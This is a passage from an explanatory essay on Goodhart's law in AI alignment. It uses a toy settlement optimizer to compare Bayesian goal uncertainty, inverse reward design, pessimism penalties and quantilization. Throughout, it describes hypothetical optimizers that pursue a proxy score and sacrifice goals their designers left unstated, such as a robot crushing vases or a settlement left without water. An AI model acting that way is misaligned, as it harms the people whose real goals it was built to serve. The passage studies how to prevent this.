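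Aircraft designers could tell a design was bad when it failed to fly. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky doubts that goals are corrected in the same way. He writes that reality "hits back" when a belief leads to a wrong prediction, but not when a goal works well in the tested cases and badly elsewhere.

Whether people get a warning depends on how much the optimizer changes at once and what they measure. If the settlement's optimizer moved one worker at a time from water to food, the number of people the settlement could support would drop from 500 to 400 after the first move. Anyone tracking that number would know something was wrong while it was still easy to reverse. If the optimizer moved all five workers at once, the first sign of trouble would be a total lack of water. If the settlement tracked only its food supply, each of the five moves would look like progress.

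## Spreading belief over many possible goals

The settlement gave its optimizer a single score to maximize. It could instead have presented the food score as its best guess at what it wanted, and asked the optimizer to allow for other goals the settlement might have had in mind. The optimizer would then give each candidate goal a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Its prior would be over what makes a plan worth anything, rather than over how much each project is worth, as it is for a firm that shrinks its estimates. This is the most ambitious way to extend the Bayesian correction to goals that leave something out.

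### Treating an instruction as an example

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues for spreading belief over many possible goals. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. Its designers add a penalty for running over a baby. The robot then avoids the baby but drives over some vases, which people also valued. When designers forbid bad actions one at a time, the robot will often take the closest bad action they forgot to forbid.

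Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. From other labelled examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, each at a tenth of the value of a baby. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for crushing the baby. It then loses 10 for crushing a valued object, so its expected loss from crushing an unknown object is 10/6, or about 1.7 points. The robot will go around the object if that takes one extra turn, but not if it takes two.

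The designers may also underestimate how many objects they value. Armstrong imagines that they first estimate one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, when in hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that detects the pattern in these corrections can adopt the one-in-three estimate directly. The expected loss from crushing an unknown object is then 3.3 points, so the robot will accept a detour of up to three turns to avoid it.

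The robot is much like an internet company that learns its prior from thousands of past tests, because each unknown object belongs to a familiar class and the robot knows roughly how often people value members of that class. Armstrong acknowledges that there are kinds of uncertainty nobody has thought of, and that an AI would need a model broad enough to include them. He also tells a reader that he is only trying to stop an AI from maximizing a narrow goal and behaving very badly, not to find the best goal.

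### Inferring the goal behind a score

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already turned a similar idea into an algorithm. They assume that designers tend to write scores that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. A score is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and may be no evidence at all about what the designer wants elsewhere. In their model, the probability that a designer with a given true goal writes a given score is proportional to

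exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour the score produces in training)

where *β* measures how good the designer is at writing scores. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true goal, given the score.

Suppose a designer can write one of two scores, and *β* is 1. If her true goal is X, the first score leads to behaviour worth 5 and the second to behaviour worth 3, so she writes the first with a probability of 88%. If her true goal is Y, both scores lead to behaviour worth 5, so she writes the first with a probability of 50%. Seeing the first score therefore multiplies the odds of X against Y by 1.76. But if two goals give the same value to everything that could happen in training, seeing the score doesn't change the odds between them.

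Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes a score that works well in a training world without lava. She would have written the same score whether or not she minded the robot crossing lava, so the robot shouldn't conclude from it that lava is harmless. In another version, two sensors agree in training, but in the test one reads some cells as grass and the other reads them as the target. A robot that follows the score literally heads for those cells, while the robot using inverse reward design goes to a target on which both sensors agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than following the score literally, even when the designer had not built a lava detector, though these worlds are small and artificial.

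The method works very well on the settlement. Food, water, the average of the two and the smaller of the two all fit its past plans equally well, so the planners' choice of the food score doesn't favour any of these four goals over the others. If the prior gives each a probability of a quarter, the expected value of a plan that uses all ten workers is

(*a* + *b* + (*a* + *b*)/2 + min(*a*, *b*))/4 = (15 + min(*a*, *b*))/4

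This is highest when *a* and *b* are both 5. The forecast is then 5, which is correct, and the settlement gets the highest possible true value. Shrinking the food figures achieved neither result, because it left out the possibility that food was the wrong thing to measure.

Success depends on the prior. The optimizer moves everyone to food if the food goal is more probable than the water goal and the true goal combined. A prior that strongly favours food, perhaps because the planners wrote down food as the goal, therefore leads to the same disaster.

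In Lavaland, maximizing expected value may not keep the robot out of the lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximizing expected value is equivalent to planning with the average of the possible reward functions. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being good and bad, its average reward for crossing lava is zero, and it will drive through whenever that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prevent this with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, including choosing the plan with the best worst-case reward. The Bayesian calculation identifies where the score is unreliable, and the risk-averse rule keeps the robot away from those places.

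### A mixture of wrong goals

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski replied to Armstrong and withdrew his earlier claim that Bayes' rule beats regressional Goodhart. His first objection is that a weighted average of several slightly wrong goals is another slightly wrong goal. If optimizing one such goal very hard is dangerous, he sees no obvious reason why optimizing the average should be safe.

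The danger remains even if the true goal is one of the candidates. The true goal's probability determines how much the optimizer will give up on the other goals for its sake, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. Demski roughly estimates that the true goal is certain to get some consideration only if its probability is above one half. Otherwise, the optimizer may sacrifice it completely for large enough gains on the other candidates.

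The settlement shows this when there are only two candidates, the true goal with probability *p* and the food score with probability 1 − *p*. For plans with *a* between 5 and 10, the expected value is

*p*(10 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = 10*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*a*

If *p* is below one half, the expected value rises with *a*, so the optimizer puts all ten workers on food. With *p* = 0.4, that plan has an expected value of 6, compared with 5 for an even division. The settlement gets no water, even though the optimizer assigned a 40% probability to people needing it. Once *p* exceeds one half, the optimizer switches to the even division.

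The optimizer has made no mistake, given its beliefs. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) defends this kind of choice. A robot stands between two squares, and only one gives a reward for each turn spent there. The robot can't find out which, but it thinks the left one is slightly more likely, so it goes left and stays. Suppose someone cares only about the right square but doesn't know which square the robot will favour. Over 100 turns, they can expect about 50 turns on their square if the robot picks one and stays. If it keeps walking back and forth, it spends half its time in the middle, and they get about 25. They should therefore prefer a robot that commits to one square.

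Armstrong thinks people fear this behaviour in practice because they know things about their goals that the example leaves out. The true goal is probably complicated, so a prior that favours simple goals will give it too little weight. It may also be harder to satisfy than the alternatives, in which case the optimizer will put its effort into the easier ones. Many things people value also have diminishing returns. Armstrong concludes that Goodhart effects are not a major worry if the optimizer's beliefs account for all this, and that the hardest part is including the true goal among the candidates and giving it a reasonable probability.

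### Steep losses and diminishing returns

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing a vital component is very costly, the optimizer will protect it even at a low probability. Suppose the true goal subtracts 98 whenever *b* is below 1. Putting everyone on food then has an expected value of

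10(1 − *p*) − 98*p*

while keeping one worker on water has an expected value of

9(1 − *p*) + *p*

The second is higher if *p* is above 1%, so the optimizer keeps exactly one worker on water for any *p* between 1% and 50%. This avoids the disaster, but the true value is 1 instead of 5.

The true goal in the original example was already fragile, since people with no water got nothing from their food. That fragility didn't protect them, because the last unit of water was worth no more than any other. To protect them, the optimizer has to know that the loss is steep and where it begins. If the penalty of 98 applied whenever *b* was below 4, the optimizer would keep four workers on water for any probability between about 4% and one half, and the true value would be 4.

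Diminishing returns produce a more gradual compromise. Suppose both candidate goals value the logarithm of what they measure, so that each doubling is worth the same. When *p* is at most one half, the optimizer maximizes

*p* log *b* + (1 − *p*) log *a*

and the best plan has *b* = 10*p*. With *p* = 0.4, the settlement can support 400 people, and with *p* = 0.1 it can support 100. In this case, the probability of the true goal does determine the share of workers assigned to water.

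Demski mentions a rule that has the same effect here. It raises the value of each candidate goal to the power of that goal's probability and multiplies the results. If any of the values is zero, the product is zero, so the optimizer will never sacrifice a goal completely if it can avoid doing so. Demski expects this rule to have its own problems. For example, the optimizer could reject a plan that was excellent for every goal except an absurd one with a probability of one in a billion.

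Armstrong also suggests a general form for the goal, a smoothed minimum over all the features people might care about. This protects the features that matter, but it also uses resources on features that don't. If the settlement added one useless product to the list and took the plain minimum of the three, it would divide its workers equally and get a true value of 3.3. With ten useless products, the true value would be 0.8. The goal also protects only the features on the list.

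An uncertain optimizer can also ask which goal is right. With *p* = 0.4, learning the answer before acting would raise its expected value from 6 to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 units for the answer. One reader of Demski's post argued that such questions would prevent most disasters, because any plan that scored very badly under a plausible goal would be worth asking about. Demski answered that the optimizer will eventually have learned all it can without giving up too much, and will then maximize whatever mixture of goals remains. The incentive to ask also depends on the prior. If *p* were 1%, the answer would be worth only 0.05 units.

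### Pessimism about goals

A forum comment, apparently by the independent AI alignment researcher Dearnaley, describes this version of Goodhart's law as a problem that statisticians solved decades ago. It suggests subtracting a multiple of the Knightian uncertainty from each plan's expected value, with five standard deviations as a rule of thumb. Uncertainty is Knightian when the reasoner doesn't know which model is right and can't put reliable odds on the answer.

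This works well on the settlement. The plan with everyone on food is worth either 0 or 10, so with *p* = 0.4 it has an expected value of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.9. The even division is worth 5 under both goals, so its standard deviation is zero. Subtracting just a quarter of a standard deviation makes the even division the better choice. Subtracting five standard deviations gives the settlement the full value of 5 whenever the true goal has a probability above about 1%.

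The comment cites Smith and Winkler, but their method involves no such subtraction. If the prior is right, a penalty on top of the posterior mean can lower the expected value of the choice but never raise it. The penalty can even make the optimizer reject a plan that is certain to be better. Suppose one plan is worth 5 under either of two equally likely goals, and another is worth 6 under one and 20 under the other. The second plan averages 13 with a standard deviation of 7, so subtracting five standard deviations leaves −22, and the optimizer chooses the first.

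The penalty therefore protects against a bad prior, and its size should depend on how bad the prior is likely to be. A related post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, acknowledges that reasoners usually don't know well how much Knightian uncertainty they face. It recommends pessimism anyway, because random changes to a world that people have carefully arranged usually make it worse. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much caution to use, so the problem remains unsolved.

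### When the true goal is not on the list

All these calculations included the true goal among the candidates, a condition called realizability. Bayesian reasoning can go badly wrong without it. Suppose an adviser believes that either 20% or 90% of promising plans succeed, when the real figure is 60%. The results fit 90% slightly better than 20%, so after 1,000 plans the adviser will be practically certain of 90%. If the real figure were about 58%, the results would fit both hypotheses equally well in the long run, and the adviser could swing from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other.

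Someone who compared the adviser's forecasts with the results would soon see that only 60% of the plans succeeded. Demski therefore wants forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by raising or lowering all forecasts of a given size. If plans with a predicted value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will lower its forecasts for them and may instead choose a plan with a predicted value of 0.989. Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration unless the truth is among the hypotheses.

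Demski thinks calibration solves much of regressional Goodhart but helps much less with extremal Goodhart, because a learner can correct its forecasts only where it has seen enough results. The settlement's forecasts could be perfectly calibrated across all past plans and still be wrong by 10 for the plan the optimizer chooses.

It is very hard to ensure that the truth is on the list. *Against strong bayesianism* notes that an ideal Bayesian would have to include every way the universe could be, which in practice means listing every possible computer program and working out what each predicts. One reader of Demski's post proposed a weaker condition, that every plan unacceptable under the true goal also be unacceptable under at least one candidate. The water goal in the four-goal example was such a candidate. It was false, but it gave the plan without water a value of zero. Demski replied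 that candidates that correctly rule out a plan can still be outweighed by the others if the optimizer maximizes the average.

Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary, and tries to guarantee it by defining the right goal as the result of a specified process for working out people's preferences. A large enough set of candidates must then contain that goal, but the definition itself can still be wrong. Suppose the settlement defines its goal as whatever people say they want in a survey. At first the optimizer can't predict their answers, so it takes their objections to its plans into account. Once it can predict the survey perfectly, it has no uncertainty left about the goal and learns nothing new from their objections. If the survey omits water, the optimizer will then be certain of the wrong goal.

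### Wide searches and flawed priors

A flaw in the prior, like a rare but enormous measurement error, does more harm when an optimizer considers more plans, because the optimizer is more likely to come across it. Demski expects unfamiliar plans to cause most of the trouble. There are more of them, and the candidate goals disagree about them more, so some will probably have a higher average across those goals than any familiar plan.

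Making the prior broader can create such flaws. The goal 100*a* − 99*b* fits the settlement's records perfectly, because *a* and *b* were always equal. Suppose an optimizer gives this goal a probability of 1% and the true goal 99%. Putting everyone on food is worth 1,000 under the strange goal, so its expected value is 10, compared with 5 for an even division, and the optimizer chooses it because of a goal it considers very unlikely. Armstrong proposes rescaling all the goals, for example so that each runs from 0 for its worst available plan to 1 for its best. The even division then has an expected value of 0.995 and the all-food plan 0.01. He admits that every standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

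The *AISC team report* accepts that maximizing expected value is right for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal. But the agent's choice can be very sensitive to the prior, and after deployment it may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values. The expected value it calculates is then only a proxy for the one it would calculate with ideal beliefs, and maximizing this proxy runs into Goodhart's law again. The team doubts that adding a prior over possible priors would help, since the first prior was supposed to contain everything the agent knew. Their best guess is that a good prior must include everything the designer knows about where the proxy might fail, even rules such as not killing people.

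### Choosing at random from the better plans

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard the optimizer searches instead of trying to perfect its beliefs. The optimizer starts with a base distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a competent person might propose. It ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

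No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, this gives the bound

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

With *q* = 10%, the optimizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of a plan drawn at random from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which plans cause it.

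Suppose that 90% of the plans the settlement's planners would propose put five workers on food, 9.9% put six, and 0.1% put all ten. A maximizer would choose ten, which has a true value of zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% would keep only the plans with six or ten, and would choose ten 1% of the time. Its average true value would be 3.96, far better than the maximizer's but worse than the 4.90 the settlement would average by following a random proposal, because selecting for food lowers true value here. The shortfall from the best possible value of 5 grows from 0.104 with a random proposal to 1.04 with the quantilizer, exactly the tenfold increase the bound allows.

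The optimizer also gives up some value when the proxy is good. If the plans' scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million plans averages 4.9. Demski likes that a designer who is more confident in the goal can safely choose a smaller *q* and give up less of this value. He suspects that representing uncertainty about the goal, however carefully, justifies only limited optimization.

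One of his readers objected that value fragility should defeat the method, because even among the best 1% of possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms, most would be worthless. Demski replied that the base distribution should cover actions or plans, not arrangements of atoms. Even random commands to a robot's motors would rarely rearrange the planet. For the same reason, a quantilizer will almost never find a brilliant plan that no one in the base distribution would have proposed.

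The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If one plan in 10,000 is disastrous and *q* is 1%, each decision may carry a 1% risk of disaster. Over 100 independent decisions with that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.
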